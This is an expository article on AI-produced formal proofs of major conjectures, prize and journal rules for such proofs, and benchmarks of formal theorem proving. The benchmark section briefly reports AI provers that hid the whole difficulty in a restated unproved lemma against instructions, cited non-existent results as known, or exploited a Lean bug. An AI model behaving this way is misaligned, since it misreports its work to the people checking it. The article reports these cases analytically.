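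Tao also expects AI to help least with the last stage. There is some reason to doubt this, because in autumn 2026 Ben Green and Sernau both used AI models to help simplify AI-generated proofs. A shorter proof isn't automatically the right one, and experts still have to agree on how to present it in a textbook. But finding a simpler argument is a large part of that work, and AI systems can evidently do some of it.

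His main practical conclusion is that mathematicians should give less credit for solving a problem first and more for exposition, refereeing and putting results into their final form. Bessis's definitions are an example of what the current system undervalues. The case for the change doesn't depend on whether the Riemann code counts as a proof.

### Which disagreements are about words

The dispute can be restated without the word "proof", using "certified derivation" for code that has passed the checks and "explained argument" for an argument whose main ideas experts can follow. In November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis had a certified derivation but not a fully explained argument. Hales, De Toffoli and Duede could all agree with that. They could also agree that the certificate gives excellent reason to believe the theorem, and that mathematicians should keep trying to explain it. Their remaining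 disagreement is mostly about which of the two should be called a proof. That choice adds nothing to what is known about the zeta function, but it has consequences where a rule or a prize uses the word.

Other disagreements would remain after the change of vocabulary. Whether we know a computer-checked theorem a priori is a real question in philosophy, but no experiment will settle it and mathematicians can work without an answer. How much effort to put into explanation is a question of values. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) argues that people who expect machines to replace mathematicians mistakenly believe that the main purpose of mathematics is to prove theorems. Someone who holds that belief will see less reason to fund years of work explaining a result that is already certain.

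Part of the dispute is factual. Rav's view implies that an unexplained proof contributes much less to later mathematics than an explained one. People can test this over the next few years by comparing what mathematicians do with the Riemann code and with the Euler proof, which came with a readable paper on the same day. How long it will take to explain the Riemann code is also an open question, though Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years.

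Whether someone needs to understand a proof depends in practice on what they want from the theorem. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Riemann's 1859 remark that he had put aside the search for a proof because his immediate purpose didn't require one. Mathematicians whose papers assume the hypothesis can likewise drop the assumption now without understanding the code. But a number theorist who wants to prove the corresponding statement for the L-functions of elliptic curves, which the release does not cover, has to know why the method works before adapting it.

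## What prize bodies, journals and mathematical communities require

Individual mathematicians can decide for themselves what they need to know about a proof before they rely on it, but a journal or prize committee needs a rule it can apply to everyone. The best-known rules predate the AI proofs of 2026, and editors had already struggled with a similar problem when they received a proof about stacking spheres.

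### The proof that referees could not certify

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74 percent. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, part of it joint work with his student Samuel Ferguson. The proof reduced the problem to a very large but finite set of calculations, and came to about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data.

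The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field, assigned twelve referees, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth, to Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. After about four years, they reported that they were 99 percent certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, told Hales that the referees had run out of energy and would not be able to certify them later either. The 99 percent figure was the referees' judgment and was not calculated. It covered both the text, which referees know how to check, and the code, which was the main source of doubt.

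The journal published a shortened version anyway in 2005, and the full proof appeared in *Discrete & Computational Geometry* a year later. The *Annals* also adopted a policy for computer-assisted proofs of exceptionally important theorems. Referees check the human part in the usual way. For the computer part, they examine how the authors guarded against rounding errors and programming mistakes, but they don't necessarily check the code line by line.

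Hales started a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture in 2003, and his team finished it in 2014. They found errors in the original text, all repairable, and published a list of corrections in 2010. In the final formal theorem, the conjecture follows from two other statements. One is a collection of inequalities, which took about 5,000 hours of processor time to prove separately. The other is a classification of certain graphs, which the team had proved in a different proof assistant, so somebody had to confirm that the statement was the same in both systems.

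The proof of the Kepler conjecture had been in print for nine years when a team finished a formal version, and the referees of the original could not fully vouch for it. *Forum of Mathematics, Pi* published the formal proof in 2017. The Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, has a certificate but no refereed paper.

### The Clay Institute's rules

The Riemann hypothesis, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Yang–Mills problem are all Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which its board approved in September 2018, allows an award only if four conditions hold:

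1. A "Qualifying Outlet" has published the solution.
2. At least two years have passed since publication.
3. The solution has achieved general acceptance in the global mathematics community.
4. It satisfactorily answers the questions in the problem's official description.

The institute judges the last two in its sole discretion. The rules do not mention formal proofs, proof assistants or AI.

A qualifying outlet must normally be a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute. It needs a named editorial board, an editor who knows whom to ask for a review, a published process by which experts verify each paper, and a listing in MathSciNet. Levent Alpöge's archive of Lean code meets none of these conditions. He can't send it to the institute either, because it accepts no direct submissions and ignores supplementary material from authors. Even after a paper appears, if it relies on code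 that the journal itself has not published, the institute could treat that code as supplementary and disregard it.

The institute may relax or remove its requirements for publication outlets if experts it chooses advise that a published solution is likely to be correct. A Lean certificate gives those experts an unusually good reason to say so. But the exception changes only where the solution may appear, and the solution must still wait two years and win general acceptance.

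The institute can be flexible about journals, as it was with Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. Perelman posted the proof online in 2002 and 2003 and never submitted it to a journal. Several teams then spent years writing out the details, and in 2010 the institute awarded him the prize under an earlier version of the rules, though he declined it. His preprints were terse, but experts could follow them well enough to fill in the gaps. Readers of the Riemann code have the opposite problem, because it contains every detail but very little explanation.

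To judge general acceptance, the institute may consider the number and quality of articles, books and conferences that discuss the solution, any other awards it has won, and anything else that indicates a consensus. None of these criteria strictly requires anyone to understand the proof. Mathematicians could write many good papers about checking, shortening and applying the code for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without explaining its main estimate. The institute would decide whether those papers were enough.

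If the institute decides that a solution deserves detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts on the problem. The deliberations normally stay secret for fifty years, and the institute will not explain its decision to the people whose work it evaluated. The public may therefore never learn how much weight it gave to a formal proof.

The rules also treat Navier–Stokes differently from most of the other problems, which matters because OpenAI's blow-up needs an external force. If a counterexample to a problem such as the Riemann hypothesis only removes a special case and leaves a reformulated problem standing, the institute can pay the author a small sum and keep the main prize. It doesn't have that option for Navier–Stokes, where a resolution in either direction goes through the standard evaluation. OpenAI's theorems match two of the official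 alternatives, so the institute would find it hard to say that the proof answers the wrong question, although it has the discretion to do so.

The prize for Yang–Mills requires a "complete mathematical solution". The official problem asks for proof both that the quantum theory exists and that it has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI has proved existence, which is not eligible on its own.

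### What the institute has said since September

The Clay Mathematics Institute responded to OpenAI's result on 11 September 2026 with its *Navier-Stokes Announcement*. It wrote that the problem had "apparently been settled" and hoped for "waves of new human understanding" as people analysed the work. It described its own process as "deliberately unhurried".

The Clay Mathematics Institute's statement of 4 December on the Riemann hypothesis says that a proof "had been found and formally verified". The institute calls this a moment of enormous historic significance, but says that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. It acknowledges that it wrote its rules when formal verification was much less developed, but thinks their principles remain valid. It says these principles concern "both correctness and the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

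The institute did not say that it was withholding or refusing the prize, although AIAIAI.FYI's headline was that it "withholds $1 million until humans understand it". Nor did it explicitly say that formal verification fails to meet the rules. It could not have made an award that month whatever it thought of the code, because the rules require a two-year wait after publication and the announcement was two weeks old.

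The headline has some basis, since the institute calls human understanding "required". However, the rules mention general acceptance but not understanding. The institute probably expects acceptance to come from understanding, as it did for Perelman's proof, and will probably read its rule that way. If mathematicians accept the Riemann proof because of the machine checks and still cannot explain it years later, the institute will have to decide whether to insist on understanding or apply the rule as written.

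### Authorship and responsibility

In early 2023, after several papers had listed ChatGPT as an author, the publisher Springer Nature and the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, both said that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. Human authors must disclose how they used such tools and are responsible for the whole paper.

A journal that applies this rule could not publish Claude's five pages on the invariant subspace problem under Claude's name. Someone at Anthropic would have to be the named author, which seems acceptable because Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument. It is less clear what the rule requires of Alpöge, who admits he has not mastered large parts of the Riemann proof.

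An author of formal code can vouch that the statement is the intended one, that the proof uses only standard axioms, and that other people can repeat the checks. This is arguably a firmer commitment than most authors make, because a stranger can test every part of it. But an author also has to answer referees who ask why a lemma is true or whether the method extends to another case. The 2023 rules were written with chatbots that invent references in mind, not proofs that a kernel has accepted, and they don't specify whether an author who cannot answer such questions is taking enough responsibility.

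Some publications accept code as the main contribution. The *Archive of Formal Proofs*, which Isabelle users have run since 2004, referees collections of formal proofs and rechecks them as Isabelle changes. It accepts only Isabelle code, so it could not publish the Lean proofs of 2026.

The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) says that questions of authorship and credit "will need to be resolved", but does not propose an answer. The Navier–Stokes paper names OpenAI as its author while acknowledging that mathematicians and AI models produced it together. The society points out that the proof follows a strategy closely related to one that Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested. It also considers OpenAI's use of an internal model that other mathematicians cannot access a major problem for open science.

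A prize makes the question of credit more urgent. Perelman declined his prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, saying that Richard Hamilton's contribution was no smaller than his own. The Institute promises to pay special attention to whether a solution "depends crucially" on earlier insights, and it can give part of the award to the people who published them. Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng could therefore have a claim to part of the Navier–Stokes prize. The rules provide for awards to people and their heirs, but do not cover cases where a company or an AI system did most of the work.

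Terence Tao has proposed giving less credit for being first and more for explaining a result. This would change what journals reward, but someone would still have to determine who did what in these cases, and AI companies rarely publish enough about their systems' work for outsiders to do so.

### What Lean users wanted from a proof

Lean users had no agreed standard for proofs of famous problems a year before the Riemann announcement. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion on their online forum, complained that Lean had "no clear notion of “correctness”" when the author might be a crank or an AI system. Jason Rute, who had worked on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, was sympathetic to outsiders because he had twice seen complete unknowns prove theorems near his own field. Both proofs were unreadable, but mathematicians still refereed them.

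He asked for clear documentation, more testing of Comparator, and carefully specified target theorems. To specify the targets, he wanted each important open problem to have a "challenge file", the short statement file that Comparator needs. A trusted party has to write it, ideally before anyone has a proof, so that nobody can adjust the statement, deliberately or not, to fit what a system managed to prove. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis served this purpose in November 2026.

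Most open problems had no such file. Joseph Myers, another participant, said that Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures, for instance, needed more than 4,000 lines of its own supporting code. Yaël Dillies replied that DeepMind was more or less paying him to move that material into Mathlib. Boris Alexeev thought misstated theorems were the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat.

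Timothy Chow distinguished famous conjectures from the ordinary lemmas in a preprint. Experts can agree on one formal statement of a famous conjecture and reuse it for every claimed proof. With an ordinary lemma, the referee has to compare the Lean version with the written one, and Chow thought an average referee would find this very hard even if the author was helpful. Elliot Glazer described a referee who has no idea what to check in a paper that leaves one technical lemma to Lean. His only advice was to consult a Lean expert. Most papers that use Lean will probably be of this kind, so the smooth handling of the Riemann proof is weak evidence of how journals will cope with them.

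Chow also suggested disputed proofs by competent mathematicians as test cases. One was Per Enflo's claimed positive solution to the invariant subspace problem, which Claude's counterexample has since refuted. If Enflo had tried to formalise his argument, he would have got stuck at whichever step was wrong, and the three years of uncertainty might have ended sooner.

Rute would have tolerated an extra axiom in some cases, for example in place of an important earlier theorem that was too hard to formalise, but he warned that every axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust". By autumn 2026, such axioms had become harder for a well-funded project to justify, because Anthropic's agents had formalised the deep theorems behind Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days.

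Niels Voss collected earlier episodes that had taught the community to be careful:

- In April 2025, Wang Jingting noticed that some proofs in a paper on the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 were invalid. They relied on a bug in an old version of Lean, which could insert a `sorry` without a warning. `#print axioms` would have exposed it.
- In July 2025, the company Harmonic announced olympiad proofs that trusted Lean's compiler to do some calculations. Kim Morrison reviewed each use by hand and concluded that they were fine, though a bit scary.
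- In November 2024, someone proposed paying automatic rewards for Lean proofs. Mario Carneiro objected that Lean was not designed for this and that money would encourage people to look for exploits.

Carneiro's objection applies to the Millennium Prizes too. If the Clay Institute paid a million dollars for the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the kernel accepted, then for a few days in July 2026 someone could have used the Collatz bug to claim the prize. The two-year wait prevents this, although re-checking a proof with several repaired checkers takes far less time.

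Glazer imagined a website where anyone could paste a proof of the Riemann hypothesis into a text box and get back either "Congratulations" or the first error found. Lean's `lake check` command now does much of what he wanted, though a text box could not have handled 17 million lines. Kevin Buzzard's four questions on Xena gave mathematical communities a short list of criteria for the certificate.

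### Why a correct proof may not belong in a library

A certificate is enough for people to rely on a theorem, but not for Mathlib to include its proof. Other people will build on what is in the library, so reviewers ask whether a definition is general enough and works well with what is already there. Myers wrote on the forum that a new definition needs enough basic lemmas to show that it means what its author intended, and enough for someone to use it comfortably in a serious proof. He warned that there can be a gap between these two standards.

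AI-written code often fails these standards even if every theorem in it is true. It might define a concept only for the case its proof needs, or mark a useful lemma as private. Somebody also has to repair the code every time the library changes. An AI system could do much of the repair, but the maintainers would still have to decide whether they wanted the result.

Size is another obstacle. Mathlib has grown to about 2.5 million lines since 2017, an average of roughly 280,000 a year. At that pace, its reviewers would need about 60 years for the original Riemann code and about three months for Luke Sernau's compact edition. They would presumably not want either as it stands. The proof also had to build established theories that Mathlib lacked, and these are better candidates for inclusion because other proofs need them too.

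### The Yang–Mills committee

Physicists base their account of the strong nuclear force on Yang–Mills theory, which they have used successfully for half a century without a proof that its quantum version makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a formal proof that it does. The company had given its material to a group of five physicists and mathematicians chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross. The group had neither expected nor asked for it. One member, Arthur Jaffe, had written the official description of the prize problem with Edward Witten.

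On 25 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) set out their conclusions in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. They write that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed is Yang–Mills theory.

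The theorem that some quantum field theory exists in four dimensions would be true but nearly worthless, because physicists have long known of such theories in which particles never interact. A formal statement has to include enough conditions to single out the intended theory, and for Yang–Mills nobody had an agreed list of those conditions in Lean. The committee formulated stronger tests of its own, and OpenAI's construction passed them.

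The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on, but did not treat this as a reason to doubt the theorem. A journal could likewise accept the mathematics and send the paper back to have its references corrected, though OpenAI had already announced the result.

The committee held back the proof while checking it, which was controversial. On 3 November Douglas and colleagues said they were still comparing the definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and hoped to release the Lean proof the following week. Lausson (2026), in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*, reported that the proof came out on 10 November with a part still missing, after weeks of frustration among mathematicians. On 25 November the committee released all the remaining material, marked as unassessed,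 together with the problems it knew of.

Douglas and colleagues still think a short, fixed delay is worthwhile, because readers would then receive the proof together with an explanation of what it establishes. But they concede that the group applying such a policy should not set it. They would like physicists to discuss the question openly, preferably under a professional society, and promise not to delay any more releases until that discussion has happened.

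The Riemann proof had no such delay, and dozens of strangers reproduced its checks within days. They could do so because its formal statement had been in Mathlib for years. Yang–Mills had no vetted statement, so an early release would have let people quickly confirm a proof of the wrong statement. Still, outsiders might have spotted the weak theorem sooner than five people working in private, as Buzzard did with OpenAI's file on Lech's conjecture. Releasing the code immediately with a clear label, as the committee now does, seems to keep most of the benefits of both approaches.

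Other mathematicians have started working on standards for such releases. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026) describes the nine-member group at the Institute for Advanced Study that advised OpenAI before its October release. The group's members are unpaid and offer advice to any AI company that wants it. They plan to publish their recommendations, which companies are free to ignore.

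### Evidence for each purpose

A machine-checked proof must therefore meet different requirements depending on what it is for. In the table, "no written rule" means that mathematicians follow custom or their own judgement.

| Purpose | Evidence people ask for | Rule for AI-written formal proofs |
|---|---|---|
| citing the result | a trusted publication, or a certificate for a formal statement that experts have vetted | no written rule |
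| building on it | the same evidence to apply the theorem, but an explained argument to adapt its method | no written rule |
| publishing it | referees who judge it correct and interesting, and human authors who answer for errors | no shared rule; the 2023 authorship policies and the *Annals* policy on computer-assisted proofs cover parts of the question |
| awarding a Millennium Prize | publication in a qualifying outlet, two years' wait, general acceptance and a full answer to the official problem | none in the Clay rules; the institute's December statement adds human understanding |
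| adding the proof to Mathlib | expert review of definitions, generality and usefulness to other proofs | the same review as for any other code |

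## What benchmarks of formal proving measure

AI companies usually announce the problems their systems solve and say little about the ones they fail on. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for scoring AI systems, so its results include the failures too. Benchmarks of formal proving are also easy to mark, because a proof checker checks the proofs.

### From a Lean file to a percentage

Each problem is a Lean file containing a theorem with `sorry` where the proof should be. The system has to supply a proof without changing the statement or adding axioms. If the checker accepts the result, the problem counts as solved. There is no partial credit, so a system that proves everything except one small lemma scores the same as one that produces nothing.

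The score depends heavily on how many times the system may try. The pass rate at k attempts, or pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If a single attempt at a theorem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For p = 5 percent, that comes to 34 percent with eight attempts and 96 percent with 64.

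A real benchmark mixes easy and hard problems. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance per attempt of solving each of 20 problems, a 5 percent chance on each of another 30, and no chance on the remaining 50. The same model's expected score rises from 11.5 percent with one attempt per problem to 30 percent with eight and 49 percent with 64, but it can't exceed 50 percent however many attempts are allowed.

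Actual scores flatten in a similar way. In *ProofGap* (2026), Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a small specialised prover, solved 2.2 percent of 3,015 exercises with one attempt at each and 4.3 percent with eight. If the exercises had all been equally hard for it, eight attempts would have solved about 16 percent, so it had almost no chance on most of them. Stronger provers also gain from more attempts. On the contest benchmark miniF2F, *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) lists the largest version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 at 82.4 percent with relatively few attempts and 88.9 percent with 8,192.

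Counting attempts works less well for agents, which can spend hours testing partial proofs in Lean and correcting their mistakes. Many benchmarks therefore cap money or time instead. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces a leaderboard from January 2026 on which a system called Aleph Prover solved 500 of 672 problems with a limit of $100 per problem, 637 with $400 and 668 with $1,400.

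### Contests and textbooks

*MiniF2F* (2021) introduced 488 problems at the level of school competitions and olympiads, and tested an early language model, GPT-f, on them. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a newer benchmark from Google DeepMind, systems now routinely solve more than 99 percent of miniF2F.

PutnamBench uses problems from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates, where the median score is typically zero. When Tsoukalas (2024) announced it on the Lean forum, existing methods could solve only one of its 640 Lean problems. The set has since grown to 672, and Logical Intelligence reported in *Aleph prover* (2026) that its system had solved them all. The proofs cost about $74 each on average, and the most expensive cost $1,469. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists several other systems with perfect scores in August and September.

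*FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025) tests graduate mathematics with algebra problems at three levels. FATE-M has 150 textbook exercises, FATE-H has 100 problems from honours and graduate courses, and FATE-X has 100 at or above the level of a PhD qualifying exam. Each model had 64 attempts.

| Set | First score | Latest score | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | about 25%, 2021 | over 99%, 2026 | *MiniF2F*; *Formal Conjectures* |
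| PutnamBench | 1 of 640, July 2024 | 672 of 672, August 2026 | Tsoukalas; Logical Intelligence |
| FATE-H | 3%, November 2025 | 66%, February 2026 | Jiang and colleagues; *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* |
| FATE-X | 0%, November 2025 | 83%, October 2026 | Jiang and colleagues; *h1* |

The last score comes from *h1* (2026), which also shows how much scores depend on the harness, the program that prompts a model and passes Lean's messages back to it. The same model solved 63, 73 or 83 of the FATE-X problems, depending on which of three harnesses it used.

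Part of the rise on FATE is not due to better models, because the models in the original test had to write each proof in one go, without seeing Lean's error messages. *Formal Conjectures* measured the effect of this restriction on a set of 100 statements, most of them already proved. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 26.5 percent in a single response and 62 percent when it could use Lean as it worked.

Jiang and colleagues also tested PhD students and postdocs in algebra, who had 2.5 hours to write ordinary proofs for five problems. The participants solved 73 percent of FATE-H problems and 21 percent of FATE-X problems. The October system scored much higher on FATE-X and also had to produce Lean code, but it was not limited to half an hour per problem.

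Progress on ProofNet, an older set of 371 undergraduate exercises, is harder to track. *Theorem proving*, a page on the tracking site Wizwand, lists a best score of 47.3 percent, which LongCat-Flash-Prover reached with 32 attempts in spring 2026. That score is lower than the February score on the harder FATE-H, probably because developers of the strongest agents have mostly stopped reporting ProofNet results.

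### DeepMind's test on open problems

All of these problems have known solutions. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of formal proving on unsolved problems. Google DeepMind ran its system AlphaProof Nexus on 353 Lean statements of open questions by Paul Erdős, which were all that volunteers had formalised by then.

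The researchers built a basic agent and a more elaborate one. In the basic agent, copies of the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro work separately, each drafting a proof, compiling it and revising it using Lean's error messages. If the proof is still incomplete when a session ends, the copy writes a note on its findings and starts the next session from that note.

The strongest agent adds a pool of drafts that its copies share. A cheaper model ranks the drafts by plausibility, clarity and novelty, so that later work tends to build on the better ones. The copies can also send individual gaps to AlphaProof, a specialised prover that DeepMind trained on olympiad-level problems.

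The strongest agent solved 9 of the 353 statements, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per success. That cost excludes spending on the 344 it did not solve. Experts confirmed that each solved formal statement matched the original question.

Problem 125, open since 1996, is an example. It concerns the sums formed by adding a number whose base-3 digits are all 0s and 1s to a number whose base-4 digits are all 0s and 1s. The question was whether, for all large N, these sums make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N. The agent proved that they do not. It had earlier settled a version with a different notion of density, which exposed an ambiguity in the original wording, and then solved the corrected version.

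Nine out of 353 is 2.5 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 1.3 to 4.8 percent by Wilson's method. The interval is the range of underlying success rates that fit the result reasonably well, if the statements are independent draws from a larger pool of similar problems. That assumption is only roughly true here. For example, two of the nine are parts of the same problem, and the agent solved them with the same technique.

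The nine statements belong to seven Erdős problems, and the agent unambiguously resolved only four of those problems (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*).

After the main run, Tsoukalas and colleagues gave the basic agent 100 attempts at each of the same nine statements, and it solved them all. The strongest agent was two to five times cheaper than the basic one on problems 125 and 138, but about half as cost-efficient on the others they compared. Smaller Gemini models in the basic agent solved none of the nine, and neither did AlphaProof alone, so most of the ability seems to come from the language model. The comparison can't show which agent would solve more problems overall, because it covers only problems the strongest agent had already solved.

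In its best unsuccessful drafts, the agent often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when the prompt told it not to. Other drafts relied on lemmas that the agent described as known results but that did not exist in the literature. Lean rejects both kinds of draft as incomplete.

### The OEIS conjectures

DeepMind's other large test used 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), where contributors often record patterns they have noticed but can't prove. Gemini translated them into Lean. Before trying a conjecture, the agent had to prove that the formal definition gave the right first few terms of the sequence.

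The agent settled 44 of the OEIS conjectures, or 9 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 6.7 to 11.8 percent. That interval doesn't overlap with the one for the Erdős statements, so the OEIS conjectures were easier for the agent. This was partly because Gemini had selected them from a larger collection as good candidates for automated proving and had excluded famous problems.

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gave the same 492 conjectures to simpler agents, which had little more than a command line, a text editor and Lean. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147, or 30 percent. Each success cost about $10 on average, roughly the same as DeepMind's estimate for its own system. Access to 476,000 mathematics papers did not change accuracy in a smaller test, and neither did a more elaborate agent.

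Claude Opus 4.8 came out about three months after the Gemini model that DeepMind used, so the comparison does not show that DeepMind's design made its results worse. People had also reviewed DeepMind's 44 results for faulty statements, while Adamczewski used the dataset as it was. He did recheck Opus's proofs with Comparator, which confirmed 144 successes.

On this benchmark, spending ten times more raises the success rate by roughly ten percentage points. On a random subset of 100 conjectures with a $200 limit, the best model, Claude Fable 5, succeeded on 44 percent. Most of these conjectures have probably received little attention. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37 percent of them, and for nearly half, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence has no references or links.

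### Open problems chosen for importance

Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, has criticised its use as a measure of AI progress because the problems vary so much in difficulty and interest. For a benchmark by the research group Epoch AI, he chose 68 conjectures that he considered among the hardest and most interesting still open in August 2026. A solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

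Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none. A pricing mistake had given Astra nearly twice the intended budget, so Adamczewski and Bloom did not count its third solution, which cost $405.

That third solution disproved a 1931 conjecture that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. In the set {1, 2, 4, 8}, every choice of members has a different sum. The first n powers of two all have this property, and the largest of them is 2ⁿ⁻¹. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of any set of n numbers with this property could be smaller than that by at most a constant factor. Astra showed that for any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, however small, some such set has a largest member below it.

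Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five conjectures, at a cost of more than $220,000. It solved one of them in all six attempts and two others in only one attempt out of three. Another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed. Pass@k flattens when, as here, only a few problems are within reach at the given budget.

The different tests give percentages that are easy to misread:

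| Open problems | Who chose them | System and limit | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 Erdős statements | volunteers, by what they had formalised | DeepMind's strongest agent, 3,000 sessions | 9 (2.5%) |
| 492 OEIS conjectures | Gemini, for suitability | DeepMind's strongest agent | 44 (9%) |
| same 492 | Gemini, for suitability | Claude Opus 4.8, $50 | 147 (30%) |
| 68 Erdős conjectures | Bloom, for interest and difficulty | GPT-6 Astra, $300 | 2 (3%) |

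Astra's 3 percent is close to DeepMind's 2.5 percent, but the two systems aren't necessarily about equally good, because Astra was tested on much harder problems. The limits also affect the scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks solutions from any source, listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October. OpenAI released many of those solutions that month, which it had produced with a stronger model and an undisclosed budget.

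DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection, which supplied most of these Erdős statements, has 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open. It also includes a frozen set of 100 open statements for comparing systems over time. The score on this set started at 0 percent by definition, and the first modest runs by DeepMind's systems solved none. Seventeen of the 100 have since been marked solved, although three of those turned out to have been settled in the literature already.

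### What a score leaves out

miniF2F and PutnamBench are saturated, meaning that the best systems score close to 100 percent and their scores can no longer show which is better. Systems can still be compared on PutnamBench by cost per problem. Some small graduate-level benchmarks were not yet saturated in spring 2026. In May, for example, *MerLean-Prover* (2026) solved 10 of the 23 theorems in FormalQualBench.

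Solutions to old contest problems are all over the internet, so a model may have seen them in training and look more capable than it is. Testing on new contests avoids this. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) describes how the company received the Putnam problems of December 2025 as the exam took place. Its system solved all 12 in Lean, eight of them within the exam time. This is good evidence that strong Putnam results don't depend on memorised solutions. Another approach is to keep the problems private, as the graduate-level benchmark ProofBench does.

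If a problem is really open, there is no published solution to leak into a model's training data. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that AI systems solved Erdős problem 397, which had already appeared in a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. Leakage also becomes possible once someone publishes a solution to an open problem. By late October, Epoch AI had not tested any model whose training data postdated the solutions to any of its 68 conjectures, but it will have to leave out the solved ones when it tests later models.

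Misstated problems can raise or lower benchmark scores. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited 13 versions of five benchmarks and found 398 faults that a program could prove. They corrected 20 problems that had been impossible as stated. Two provers that had solved none of these problems then solved three and two respectively. Statements that are too weak inflate scores. In the same paper, the provers' pass rates were lower on a version of ProofNet in which people had repaired such statements than on the original.

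Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, found that the formal statement did not match the written one for more than half of miniF2F's problems. Aleph Prover itself proposed corrections to 28 PutnamBench statements while trying to prove them, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all 28, so the perfect score is for the corrected set.

These faults don't always change a result much. An audit of 100 mostly solved statements from Formal Conjectures found 14 that did not match their source. Four were impossible to prove, so no system can score above 96 percent, and only three were weaker than intended. The other seven were at least as hard as the originals.

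Mathlib affects which problems get into a benchmark, because someone has to be able to state them in Lean. Number theory and combinatorics make up over half of Formal Conjectures, while algebraic geometry has 180 statements, or about 2 percent. DeepMind's successes were also concentrated in fields where Mathlib is mature. FATE-X goes further than most sets, with new definitions in 38 percent of its problems, but it covers only algebra. A good score in these areas is weak evidence about how a system would do on a problem like the Hodge conjecture, whose statement alone needs thousands of lines.

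The choice of problems can put one system at a disadvantage. The organisers of Lean's own formalisation leaderboard usually dropped a problem if the AI system Aristotle could solve it with a single query. This made the benchmark harder, but it also means Aristotle's ranking understates its ability.

Gaps in Mathlib can also make a system look worse at mathematics than it is. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the unit distance problem as an example. OpenAI's written solution took 18 pages, but a later formalisation took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Mathlib lacked a deep theorem that the proof uses. A system with the right idea and a $300 budget would probably have failed a formal benchmark on that problem.

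### Building new theory

All of these benchmarks supply the statement to prove, whereas a research mathematician often has to find the right definitions and lemmas first. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, finding the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them. Their benchmark also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, though many mathematicians would consider that an important result.

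The format leaves some room for theory-building. *AutoformBench* (2026) tells agents to treat gaps in Mathlib as part of the task and to develop the theory they need instead of giving up. An agent can also introduce its own lemmas on the way to a fixed theorem. Alpöge and Claude built a great deal of machinery to prove a statement that had been in Mathlib for years. But that took months, and an agent with three days and $300 will nearly always have to look for a shorter route.

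### Informal benchmarks such as FrontierMath

Many well-known mathematics benchmarks don't use formal proofs. Epoch AI's original FrontierMath consists of difficult questions with definite answers, such as numbers, that a program checks. Its first three tiers have about 300 problems that can take expert mathematicians hours or days, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). Tier 4, the hardest, originally had 48 test problems.

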